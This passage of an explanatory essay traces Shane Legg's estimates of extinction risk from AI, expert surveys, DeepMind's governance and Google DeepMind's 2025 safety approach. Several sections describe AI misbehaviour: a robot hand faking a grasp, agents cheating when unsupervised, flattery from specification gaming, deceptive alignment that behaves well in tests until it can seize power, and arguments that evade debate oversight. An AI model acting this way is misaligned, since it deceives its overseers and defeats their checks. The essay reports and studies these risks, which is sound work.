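| Richard Carrier, historian | below 10^-20 | AI with more power than its makers realised, which people can still stop | 2020 / 2040 / 2080 |
| Richard Carrier, second case | 33–67% | AI that can prevent people from taking its power away | as above |
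| Monica Anderson, AI entrepreneur | 0.00% | self-modifying AI not proved safe, probably within 100 years | 2020 / 2026 / 2034 |
| Michael Littman, Rutgers University | "epsilon" | extinction caused by badly done AI, given badly done AI | 2050 / 2062 / 2112 |
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford University | 0.01% | badly done AI, this century only | 2030 / 2050 / 2100, for AI that can do about 80% of human jobs |
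| Abram Demski, doctoral student | about 0.1% | badly done AI of roughly human level | 2017 / 2027 / 2062 |
| Peter Gacs, computer scientist | near 1% | self-modifying AI not proved safe, probably within 100 years | 90% no earlier than about 2090 |
| Donald Loveland, retired computer scientist | 95% "ultimately" | replacement by artificial life, with no time limit | 50% after about 2110, 90% by about 2210 |

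Mathematicians use epsilon to mean a tiny positive number. Three others also gave very low figures. Brandon Rohrer answered less than 1%, Tim Finin 0.1%, and Pat Hayes zero, adding that the whole idea was ludicrous.

Excluding Loveland and Carrier's second case, the highest of these figures is about 1%, a fifth of Legg's lower estimate. The real gap is wider, because Legg's estimates cover only a year, while the others cover a century or more.

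Loveland gave his 95% for a long process in which artificial minds replace people or people evolve into them, and he felt that humans were safe from an AI takeover for this century. His answer resembles Legg's remark that extinction will probably occur over the very long run.

Carrier's two figures are misleading if quoted separately. His first case is safe almost by definition, since he described it as one in which people "will prevail". In the second, his 33–67% is higher than Legg's range at both ends. He is optimistic because he puts the chance of such a machine existing below 10^-20, arguing that AI needs power grids and servers that people can switch off or bomb. No argument of this kind can support so small a number. If there were one chance in a million that Carrier was wrong, and a 1% risk of extinction if he was, the overall risk would be 10^-8, a trillion times his limit.

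Demski showed his working. He multiplied the chances that a human-level AI would be autonomous, would lack a social upbringing, would find spare computing power on the internet, would have a goal that implied human extinction, and would have no equally capable rivals:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045

Demski rounded this up to 0.001 to allow for other scenarios. The three values of 0.1 were rough translations of "somewhat low". If each were 0.3, the product would be about 0.012, or 27 times as large. He also distrusted the method because each factor he listed that might reduce the risk made the answer smaller. He wondered whether he had found so many because he had been looking for them.

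### Sudden or gradual improvement

Legg had told Kruel that self-improvement could be very fast or impossible. Littman was much closer to the second view. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he argued that a machine cannot become much more intelligent by introspection, because it has to experiment with the world to find out what works. He gave a 1% chance that a human-level machine would become massively superhuman within five years. Laurent Orseau, an AGI researcher, compared the task to improving a complete copy of a human brain. He expected slow progress, since natural selection would probably have found any easy improvements already.

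Low estimates of extinction risk make sense from people who expect AI to improve gradually, because they also expect time to notice a problem and switch the machine off. Some of those who expected a sudden change gave low estimates too. Nilsson thought it 90% likely that AI would be able to do most human jobs by 2100, and 90% likely that such a machine would become massively superhuman within five years. Multiplying the two gives roughly an 81% chance of superhuman AI this century. He put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, which implies about one chance in 8,000 if superhuman AI arrives.

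Readers commenting under *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* found this combination odd. One tried to explain it by suggesting that machines built to automate production, rather than to be superior beings, might be very capable and still have no reason to take over. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, thought rapid self-improvement nearly certain but rejected the question about extinction. He believed that people who built AI with unstable motives would never make it intelligent enough to be dangerous.

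### What would make a machine dangerous

Hayes pictured a superintelligent machine as an "unworldly boffin" that answers questions and has no ambitions. He saw no reason for a manufactured system to have any feelings about people, friendly or unfriendly. Readers replied that a machine without feelings could still do harm if it had the wrong goal and enough power to pursue it.

William Uther came closer to this worry. He expected problems less like the film *The Terminator* and more like "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. He found such problems less worrying because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone. A commenter under *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* objected that he had not thought through how bad such problems could get, since a powerful enough broom could drown everybody without intending to.

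A similar argument arose over competence. Littman described human intelligence as many layers of interacting subsystems, most of them hard to get right. One reader answered that a machine might pose an extinction risk without most of these layers, as long as it was very good at physics and engineering. Programs had learned to beat people at chess without human-like intelligence, and destroying the world might not require it either. This is a good reason not to assume that AI is safe until it reaches human level, though it leaves open why a narrow system would destroy the world, or who would give it the means.

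Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist, distinguished between a program that solves scientific problems on request and an autonomous agent with its own objectives. He thought agents with selfish objectives were very dangerous and advised against building fully autonomous ones, but declined to give a probability. Legg studied agents that act to earn rewards, so he was probably imagining something much closer to the agents Ozkural feared than to Hayes's boffin. This may explain part of the gap between the estimates of zero and 50%.

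### Familiarity with the arguments

Many LessWrong readers offered a simpler explanation, that the respondents did not know the case for worrying. One wrote that, apart from Nilsson, those in the second group seemed unfamiliar with Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Peter Bentley, of University College London, did not answer that argument when he wrote that it was more likely that "your pot plant will take over the world".

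Kruel began asking whether people knew of AIXI and related theories. Loveland had not heard of Hutter until Kruel's email. But Hayes knew this work and considered it irrelevant to practical AI.

Ignorance also cannot explain the very low estimates from two people who knew the Singularity Institute well. Carrier followed and supported its work. Demski had been reading Yudkowsky for several years and had once talked with him by phone about working together. Yudkowsky explained the risk of extinction and asked whether Demski would publish the correct logic for AI if he found it. Demski said yes, which ended the possibility of a collaboration. Among people who knew the arguments, estimates ranged from below 10^-20 to Legg's 50%.

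### Who answered Kruel

Kruel had no formal method for choosing people to interview. He wrote to researchers who were famous or often cited, people he found on Wikipedia or by searching for terms such as "AIXI", and people readers suggested. He interviewed Demski after a reader said he was afraid of Demski because Demski was capable and someone had paid him to help design a self-improving AGI.

Kruel published every answer he had permission to publish, but some people did not reply, including Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI and the first person Kruel approached. It is hard to say which way this biased the results, because researchers who found the subject silly may have ignored the email or enjoyed answering it.

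The answers were not fully independent. The invitation that XiXiDu reproduced had a space for the names of earlier interviewees, and Bentley wrote that he agreed with Hayes. Some readers also thought the questions were loaded and likely to make researchers less receptive to the subject.

AGI researchers were a tiny part of the field at the time, but AI Impacts classed 10 of the 27 respondents whose dates were detailed enough to use as AGI researchers. Their presence probably pulled the dates earlier, but it makes the low figures for extinction more striking. Littman, who had surveyed his own colleagues in 2001, thought such exercises revealed "more about the mental state of researchers than it does about the reality".

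### Two surveys from the same period

In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on AGI. They asked for the probability of a strongly negative outcome for humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AGI able to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to imitate a human in conversation. The participants disagreed, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. The sample was very small, and people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to be unusually optimistic about building it soon. A strongly negative outcome could also be much less severe than extinction.

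Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They received 170 replies from the 549 people they approached, who were attendees at two sets of conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited AI researchers. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked respondents to assume it would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

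On average, they put the probability of the worst outcome at 18%. The most cited researchers put it at 8%, and those from the AGI conferences put it at 24%. All three averages are within Legg's range, so his estimate looks much less unusual here than in Kruel's series.

Some of the contrast comes from the form of the question. Someone with no idea what would happen might have put 20% on each of Müller and Bostrom's five outcomes, whereas Kruel's open question made it easy to write "zero". Unlike extinction, an existential catastrophe can leave survivors, and Müller and Bostrom set no time limit. A few very worried people can also raise an average.

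### Later surveys

AI Impacts has since asked far more people about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was about 16%. Depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported that 2,778 researchers had given an average estimate of 5% for human extinction, calling the median an average and leaving out disempowerment.

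Wording also affected the previous survey, from 2022. The Week's *AI* gave the median for extinction or severe disempowerment as 10%, which was the answer to a version that mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI. Other respondents, asked about AI advances in general, gave a median of 5%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, so the first median should not be higher than the second. These numbers are therefore best treated as rough expressions of concern.

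Including disempowerment can greatly change an expert's answer. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, one alignment researcher at a major AI company put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% but the chance of permanent human disempowerment at 85%. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna, one of Legg's colleagues at Google DeepMind, gave an off-the-cuff estimate of about 20% for the chance that AI would kill her before 2100, as quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. This is different from both extinction and disempowerment, since she could die in a disaster that most people survived.

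The large surveys can be compared only loosely with Legg's estimate. Like most p(doom) figures, they cover a broader outcome and a longer period than his, which raises their numbers. But AI Impacts did not ask respondents to assume that human-level AI would arrive, which should lower its numbers.

In 2011, Legg's range was far above most of the numbers Kruel collected, but close to the estimates that attendees at AGI conferences gave Müller and Bostrom soon afterwards. By late 2023, his lower figure matched the median answer among thousands of AI researchers, and a large minority gave 10% or more. Legg's estimate would still be unusually high because it covered only one year.

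## What Legg has said about the risk since Google bought DeepMind

When Legg gave his 2011 estimate, DeepMind was a small, little-known start-up. On 27 January 2014, Google confirmed that it had bought the company but declined to comment further. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), an AFP report, put the price at between $400 million and $500 million, though other reports went as high as $650 million. Google had offered better terms than Facebook, which also wanted the company, according to *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from USI, the university where Legg took his doctorate.

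### The ethics board

The sale reportedly required Google to set up an ethics board. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* described the board as part of the deal. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* also reported the condition, though its writer had no idea what it would mean in practice.

Legg's part in the negotiations is poorly documented, and it is unclear whether he or one of his two co-founders first asked for a board. The idea fits his 2009 plan for a parent organisation that would oversee several AGI teams, but it would also have appealed to anyone selling a company with DeepMind's aims to a large corporation.

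The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google several times who sat on the board, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said at a press conference about DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and dealt with confidential matters.

According to Hodson, the founders and Google had signed an agreement that would give the board control of any AGI DeepMind built, which would have made it very powerful, at least formally. But Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a single meeting, held at SpaceX, of what seems to have been the same board, on which Musk sat. Both accounts could be true, since the board would have had little to control until AGI existed.

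In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. It is not publicly known whether the agreement Hodson described survived these changes.

### Papers and open letters, 2015–2018

Legg seems to have given few long interviews in the years after the sale. His public record from that time is mostly research papers and statements he signed. In January 2015 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. In 2018 he signed the institute's pledge not to help build lethal autonomous weapons. Neither the letter nor the pledge gives a probability of extinction or a date for AGI.

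The papers are more informative about what he thought could go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which he wrote with colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes a way to teach a machine a goal that is hard to write down. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to what they wanted, and the machine learned to predict their choices and act on them. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The method failed in another test, where a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

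Later that year, Legg and seven colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple computer games for testing whether a learning agent behaves safely. In one game, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut, but is present only some of the time. Two standard learning algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. Both programs were harmless, but the experiments gave Legg actual examples, which his thesis had lacked, of machines that satisfied their training while doing something their designers did not want.

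### The 2023 statement on extinction

Legg signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it.

Legg's signature is the clearest evidence that he still took extinction seriously twelve years after the interview with Kruel, but it doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was. People who put the risk at 1% over a century or at 50% within a year could have signed the same sentence. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details could support it, so it leaves out how or when extinction might happen and what anyone should do to prevent it. It also doesn't rank AI above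 pandemics, whereas Legg did in 2011.

### How Legg would make a powerful system safe

Legg explained his views on safety at much greater length in October 2023, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Patel asked him what it would take to align human-level and superhuman AI, meaning to get such systems to act on the values people want them to have. Legg thought that trying to contain or limit a really capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", and that its builders had to make it ethical from the start.

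He compared the problem to a person facing a difficult moral decision, who should calm down and think instead of acting on the first idea that comes to mind. He wanted an AI system to go through similar steps:

1. Work out which actions are available.
2. Use a good model of the world to predict what each would lead to.
3. Judge the predicted results against a set of ethical principles.
4. Carry out the most ethical option.

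Psychologists call fast, instinctive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Legg said that the language models of 2023 relied on something like System 1, because they answered immediately. He thought that training models on ratings from people or other AI systems could help a great deal but was unlikely to be very robust, because it corrected their behaviour in many individual situations but left an enormous range of others uncorrected.

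Patel objected that the usual worry is about a machine that predicts the results of its actions very well but pursues the wrong ones. He said a model that had read Mao would understand Maoist ethics along with all the others, and asked how anyone could make sure it followed the right one. Legg accepted that this was the challenge. He thought society would have to choose the principles. Engineers would then specify them to the system, and people would check that it followed them at least as well as a group of human experts would.

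He also argued that a superhuman system should keep its values, because a system that made every decision on ethical grounds would be inconsistent if it undermined its own ethics. But by the same argument, a system with bad values would keep those too, including any its builders gave it by mistake. Legg had come close to this point in 2008, when he told Yudkowsky that a superintelligent machine would understand human morality whether it meant to help people or to eliminate them. His 2023 plan therefore depends heavily on getting the values right before the system becomes too capable to correct.

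### Can people check the reasoning?

Patel pointed out that rewarding a system whenever it seemed to behave ethically might teach it to deceive. Legg agreed that this kind of training had some dangerous aspects, and said that inspecting how the system reasoned was more robust. He wanted people to question the system for some time about its understanding of ethics. After its release, others would constantly examine its decisions and reasoning.

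If an AI system made a million important decisions a day and one person could review 200, reviewing them all would take 5,000 people. The reviewers would also have to judge reasoning that might be better than their own. Legg's partial answer was Deliberative Dialogue, a DeepMind project led by Geoffrey Irving, in which AI systems debate what an agent should do and people use the debate to help them decide. This reduces the work only if the debate exposes the important flaws.

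The reasoning a system displays may also not be what determines its behaviour. If it can write out an acceptable argument but act for other reasons, the people checking it will be wrongly reassured.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how well Legg understood the problem. In the comments on *shane legg interview on alignment*, one reader accused him of either not knowing what the alignment problem was or pretending not to. The commenter thought a better model of the world and an ability to reflect would make a machine more capable but not safer. Another was more respectful because Legg had been thinking about the subject for so long, but noted that Legg had not addressed misuse, the spread of the technology or competition between developers.

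The first commenter was partly right. Legg himself told Patel that better reasoning was "a capabilities thing to some extent", which he saw as an advantage because developers would work on it anyway. But he had also asked for specified principles and human checks, which go beyond capability. He did not offer a reliable way to make a machine adopt the principles it was given. He presented all this as his own view and said that opinions within Google DeepMind varied.

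Patel also asked whether developers should commit to pausing or slowing down if their systems reached certain capabilities before specific safety measures were ready. Legg called this sensible but hard to put into concrete terms. He said Google DeepMind was thinking along similar lines. In May 2024, the company published its first Frontier Safety Framework, a policy of roughly this kind.

### What Legg thought DeepMind had done for safety

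Legg's 2008 and 2009 arguments had implied that a safety-minded team should be among those building AGI. Patel in effect asked him whether this had worked, and Legg did not know. He thought DeepMind had sped up progress in AI, perhaps modestly, but he believed much of the same work would soon have happened without it, because researchers about to publish an idea often found that someone else had a very similar one.

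In DeepMind's favor, Legg said that it had always had a safety group and had lent some credibility to a fringe subject. DeepMind's early efforts were small. Its first safety hire, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared that giving up other research would damage his career. This is consistent with what Legg had told Kruel, that culture was a bigger obstacle than money.

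This is hard to check, because nobody can observe a world without DeepMind. Legg was also judging his own company. Still, he conceded that an organisation founded partly for safety had helped to bring AGI closer, which is the strongest point against his early strategy.

Some of his technical views make that concession more serious. In 2008 he defended a powerful prediction program as a less dangerous alternative to the systems Yudkowsky feared. By 2023 he regarded large language models as incredibly good sequence predictors, and he said that going from a fantastically good predictor to a very powerful general system was "just sort of another step". If he is right, a company that builds such a predictor has already done much of the work of building a very powerful general system.

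### Regulation and the AGI Safety Council

Legg co-authored Google DeepMind's paper on technical AGI safety, published in April 2025. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, he called AGI "a very powerful technology" that "can and should be regulated". He did not tell Axios which rules he wanted or who should enforce them. He also said safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere", but that he had not seen this among researchers.

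That is the reverse of what he had described in his thesis, when researchers were the ones who avoided the subject. It also set him somewhat apart from Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said at a summit in Paris two months earlier that the biggest risk could be missing out.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a company post that Legg co-wrote, came out on the same day as the paper. It argued that even a small possibility of harm from such a powerful technology must be taken seriously. The last chapter of Legg's thesis had started from much the same idea.

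The post names Legg as the leader of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. The council works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, chair the second council. The February 2025 edition of the Frontier Safety Framework lists the AGI Safety Council among the bodies that may review the company's plans when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability.

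From these descriptions, outsiders can therefore confirm that the council exists, who leads it and what the company intends it to do, but not how well it works. Dragan and colleagues do not name its other members or describe any recommendation it has made. Outsiders would need both to find out whether the company follows advice that slows its work or costs it money. The company has been more open about the council than about the 2014 ethics board, since it has named the council's leader and published its purpose. But that leader is also the company's Chief AGI Scientist, so he is helping to oversee the risks of a technology he has been trying to build since 2010.

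### Minimal AGI, and a forecast that finally moved

Legg had told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He traced the forecast to 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and became convinced that computing power and the world's supply of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this would make algorithms that could exploit them increasingly valuable, so researchers would probably find some. He calculated that during the 2020s people would become able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected that to lead eventually to AGI.

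In December 2025 the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him on Google DeepMind's podcast. StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, a summary of the episode, gives his forecast as a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and full AGI within a decade. Minimal AGI would be able to do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do, which is close to what he had meant by AGI in the conversation with Patel. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including what only exceptional people can do. Quoting the 2028 date for AGI without the word "minimal" overstates his forecast.

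The podcast dealt largely with life after AGI. Podcast Guru's description of *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* lists the economy, work and "the extraordinary possibilities for human flourishing" among its topics. Around the same time, Legg announced that he was looking for a Chief AGI Economist who would report directly to him. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Google DeepMind*, this person would study how AGI might change scarcity and the distribution of wealth and power. Such work is useful only if people survive the arrival of AGI, but it doesn't imply that Legg had become confident they would, since even someone who put the chance of extinction at 20% would have good reason to plan for survival.

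Legg spoke about safety again in September 2026, when Google DeepMind launched its institute for essays on AGI. He told the *Financial Times* that AI must not advance faster than the controls on it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow the release of its most advanced models without stopping work on them. Legg called this "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", well short of committing to it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), added that he thought the industry still needed to discuss seriously how a slowdown would work.

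Legg also rejected claims by executives at OpenAI and Nvidia that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already AGI. He doubted that the model met even OpenAI's own definition, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

Legg kept the same number in this forecast. On the curve fitted to his 2011 forecast, the chance should have fallen to about 36% once 2025 had passed without human-level AI. If he meant roughly the same thing by human-level AI and minimal AGI, he must have become more confident that it would arrive in the years that were left.

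The institute's launch essay, which Legg wrote with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika, lists cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns. Constantin quotes a third, "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems". This is a milder description of the danger Legg raised in his thesis, where he cited Good on the intelligence explosion. The three men wanted to make sure that the benefits of AGI "far outweigh any risks". The institute says its essays reflect their authors' ideas and are not Google's official view.

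According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Legg brought forward his expected date for AGI on 25 November 2026. He therefore no longer puts the odds of AGI by 2028 at even. The change came near the end of ten days in which AI systems had helped to produce several results in mathematics and physics, including a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

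### Has he changed his mind about extinction?

Legg has given no known probability of extinction since 2011. He may have given one, since he has spoken at many events and not all of his remarks are easy to find. But his language has become milder. In 2008 he wrote of choosing a machine that "will only probably kill us", and in 2011 of one that might get rid of people "pretty efficiently". Since the sale he has spoken mostly of risks, safety and loss of control, and the only text in which he clearly referred to extinction was a joint statement.

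The simplest explanation for the missing figure is that interviewers asked about other things. Kruel asked for a probability, writing for readers who like to put numbers on their beliefs. Patel asked about alignment, dates and DeepMind's influence, but never about the chance of extinction. Axios and the *Financial Times* also have a much broader readership than the comments on Overcoming Bias. These differences could explain why Legg's public statements changed even if his opinion stayed the same. The explanation is less convincing after 2023, when journalists were regularly asking AI researchers for their p(doom) and he could easily have offered his.

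His position at Google may also have made him more careful. DeepMind was refusing interviews in early 2014, and he told Patel that he couldn't say much about how the company trained its models. "Maybe 50%" would be an alarming headline coming from Google's Chief AGI Scientist. But he has publicly supported regulation and treated a slowdown as a reasonable idea, neither of which obviously helps Google sell AI. His signature on the extinction statement is weaker evidence of independence, because Hassabis signed too. Amodei runs an AI company and still gave a number in 2025, when he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

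New evidence might have changed Legg's estimate, but it is hard to say in which direction. Language models turned out to know a lot about human ethics, and the most advanced ones now write out some of their reasoning in readable words. His 2023 plan needs both. But Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two of Legg's colleagues, warned in an essay for the DeepMind Institute that people might lose the ability to check a model's reasoning for signs of deception. 凤凰网 reported that they saw a worrying decline in GPT-6 Astra's transparency and thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to reverse it. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research.

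By 2023 Legg talked less about whether disaster would follow from human-level AI and more about how to prevent it, perhaps because he understood the systems better. In 2011 he had asked how anyone could make such an AI safe without knowing how it would work, and now he had real systems to examine. He had also revised his theory of intelligence. His universal measure depended on an arbitrary choice of reference computer, so he had come to prefer human abilities, in environments like the ones people live in, as the standard. He told Patel that the remaining obstacles to AGI looked solvable within a number of years. But a better understanding should also have made it easier to narrow his risk estimate of 5% to 50%, and he does not appear to have published a narrower one.

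## Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach, compared with Legg's early views

In April 2025, Legg co-authored a plan for reducing the risk he had tried to estimate in 2011. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains in more than 100 pages how Google DeepMind intends to keep AGI from doing enormous damage. Legg is the 26th of 30 authors and not one of the 23 core contributors, so the paper is better evidence of Google DeepMind's plans, and of what he was willing to endorse, than of his own opinions.

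The paper addresses AI systems that match or beat the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a stricter standard than the usual definition of AGI. It describes its approach as a roadmap with many unsolved problems.

### Severe harm

The plan covers only severe harm, which it defines as harm from incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It leaves the exact threshold open. A fatal crash by a self-driving car does not count, because human drivers cause fatal crashes all the time. Existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" are "clear examples of severe harm".

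Shah and colleagues give no probability for that outcome or for deceptive alignment, the risk that worries them most. For the benefits, they cite an estimate that raising living standards across the world to a respectable level for a developed country would be worth about $13,500 trillion. They believe that the benefits of AGI outweigh the risks if developers take appropriate precautions, but readers cannot check this without some idea of the size of the risks.

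A numerical estimate of the risk would also show how effective the precautions have to be. If society would accept a 0.1% chance of extinction, and the chance without precautions were 5%, the precautions would have to remove 98% of the risk. If the chance were 50%, they would have to remove 99.8%. Legg's early range included both 5% and 50%.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" recommends handling most risks by releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Nobody can do this with a disaster that humanity might not survive, so developers have to act before they have clear evidence, and some of their precautions will turn out to be useless or even harmful. As a compromise, the paper recommends working now on dangers from abilities that developers can already foresee and leaving the rest until more is known.

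Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach leaves some subjects for later, including superintelligence, which Legg had warned about in 2008. Google DeepMind expects that by the time anyone could build superintelligence, AI systems would be doing most of the safety research, with each generation helping to align the next.

### Four kinds of risk

The paper groups risks by what causes them, because different causes need different remedies:

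- Misuse: a person deliberately uses the AI to do harm, for example to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving convincing answers it knows to be wrong.
- Mistakes: the AI does harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line because nobody told it the line needed repair.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

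These risks can overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it. Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They leave out structural risks because each needs its own solution, often a new law or institution that a company cannot create alone.

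That leaves out some serious possibilities. People might gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI until they no longer control their future, even if every system does what its owner wants. The arms race that Legg feared in 2011 also depends on how companies and governments respond to one another. The paper describes its technical work as only half of the picture and governance as at least as important.

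To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind tests whether a model has dangerous abilities. If it does, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, limits access, monitors use and protects the model from theft. Its own testers then try to defeat these measures. This approach protects the public only if other developers follow it too, since a criminal can switch to a less careful company's model.

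### Five assumptions

The plan depends on five beliefs about how AI will develop:

1. Developers will continue to improve AI mainly through more computing power, more data and better learning algorithms.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, which would give it an expected score of almost 99% against the strongest player in history.
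3. Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030. The company therefore prefers safety methods that it could apply to its existing models at short notice.
4. AI that does AI research could set off a runaway acceleration.
5. Abilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research effort.

The fourth is a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion, and the authors use a growth model from economics to examine it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and assume that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers. Then:

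Growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. In the following examples, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Result |
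|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | Progress slows down |
| 1 | The same | One doubling a year |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | No limit to growth within 7.7 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | No limit to growth within 3.4 years |

Real growth would hit physical limits first. The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is about one standard error below 1, so it does not rule out an explosion. In several other fields the middle estimate was above 1, but the data were too weak to be sure. The model's estimate of speed is too high in one respect, because it ignores the computing power that experiments need, and too low in another, because it assumes that nobody builds more computers.

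In 2011, Legg told Kruel that self-improvement could be very fast or impossible. Shah and colleagues have identified something researchers can measure, though they have not settled the question.

The fifth assumption is that AI will improve smoothly relative to computing power and research effort, but not necessarily from month to month, so it is consistent with the fourth. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one year, AI could make ten years' progress in that year without violating the assumption. As evidence, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" notes that models have very rarely gone from guessing on a task to getting more than 90% right in a single step. In the two examples it describes, developers had used roughly ten times as much computing power for training, or more.

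### Why a machine might turn against people

Legg had never explained why a machine would decide to get rid of people. The 2025 paper offers a possible explanation, starting with two ways training can go wrong.

In the first, called specification gaming, developers reward the wrong thing. For example, human raters tend to prefer answers they agree with, so a model learns to flatter them. In the second, goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a goal that fits everything it saw in training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. Dragan and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to book cinema tickets that hacks into the booking system to take seats other people have reserved.

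Deceptive alignment combines both faults with the ability to plan. The system knows that its developers do not share its long-term goal, and it deliberately takes power away from people to achieve that goal. Until it can do so safely, it has a reason to behave well in tests, because its developers would correct or withdraw it if it failed. Almost any goal would give it this reason, even if it did not hate anyone.

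Shah and colleagues describe the likelihood of each part in words. They think the ability to plan is very likely to appear and that specification gaming is very common. They are much less sure that a model would learn a harmful long-term goal, and put this between "very unlikely" and "plausible", because nobody had yet seen misgeneralisation produce such a goal.

Replacing these words with invented numbers shows how much the last word matters. With 95% for planning, 90% for gaming and 1% for a harmful long-term goal, the combined chance of deceptive alignment is about 0.9%. With 30% for the harmful goal, it is about 26%, or 30 times as high. By comparison, Legg's 50% is ten times his 5%. People might still detect deceptive alignment in time.

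### Judging work that people cannot check

Developers can only reward good behaviour if they can recognise it, which becomes difficult when the AI is better at the task than the people judging it. In 2016, even expert Go players did not see at first how good one of AlphaGo's moves was.

The company's main answer is amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI. It aims to make a person's verdict as good as it would be if they understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to think. The company favours debate, in which two copies of a model try to expose flaws in each other's answers and a human judge decides which is right.

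One of their examples is a legal contract several thousand pages long. A lawyer would need a very long time to check it all, but a second AI could point to the few lines that defeat the client's purpose, and the lawyer could quickly decide whether the complaint was fair. If the claim "this contract is sound" depended on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, there would be a million claims at the bottom. But if the second AI picked the weakest claim at each level, the lawyer would have to follow only six steps.

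The method fails if the critic cannot locate the flaw. A dishonest debater could make an argument with one false step among a million and be unable to identify that step itself. The critic could then only guess. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and they have not found a general way to deal with it.

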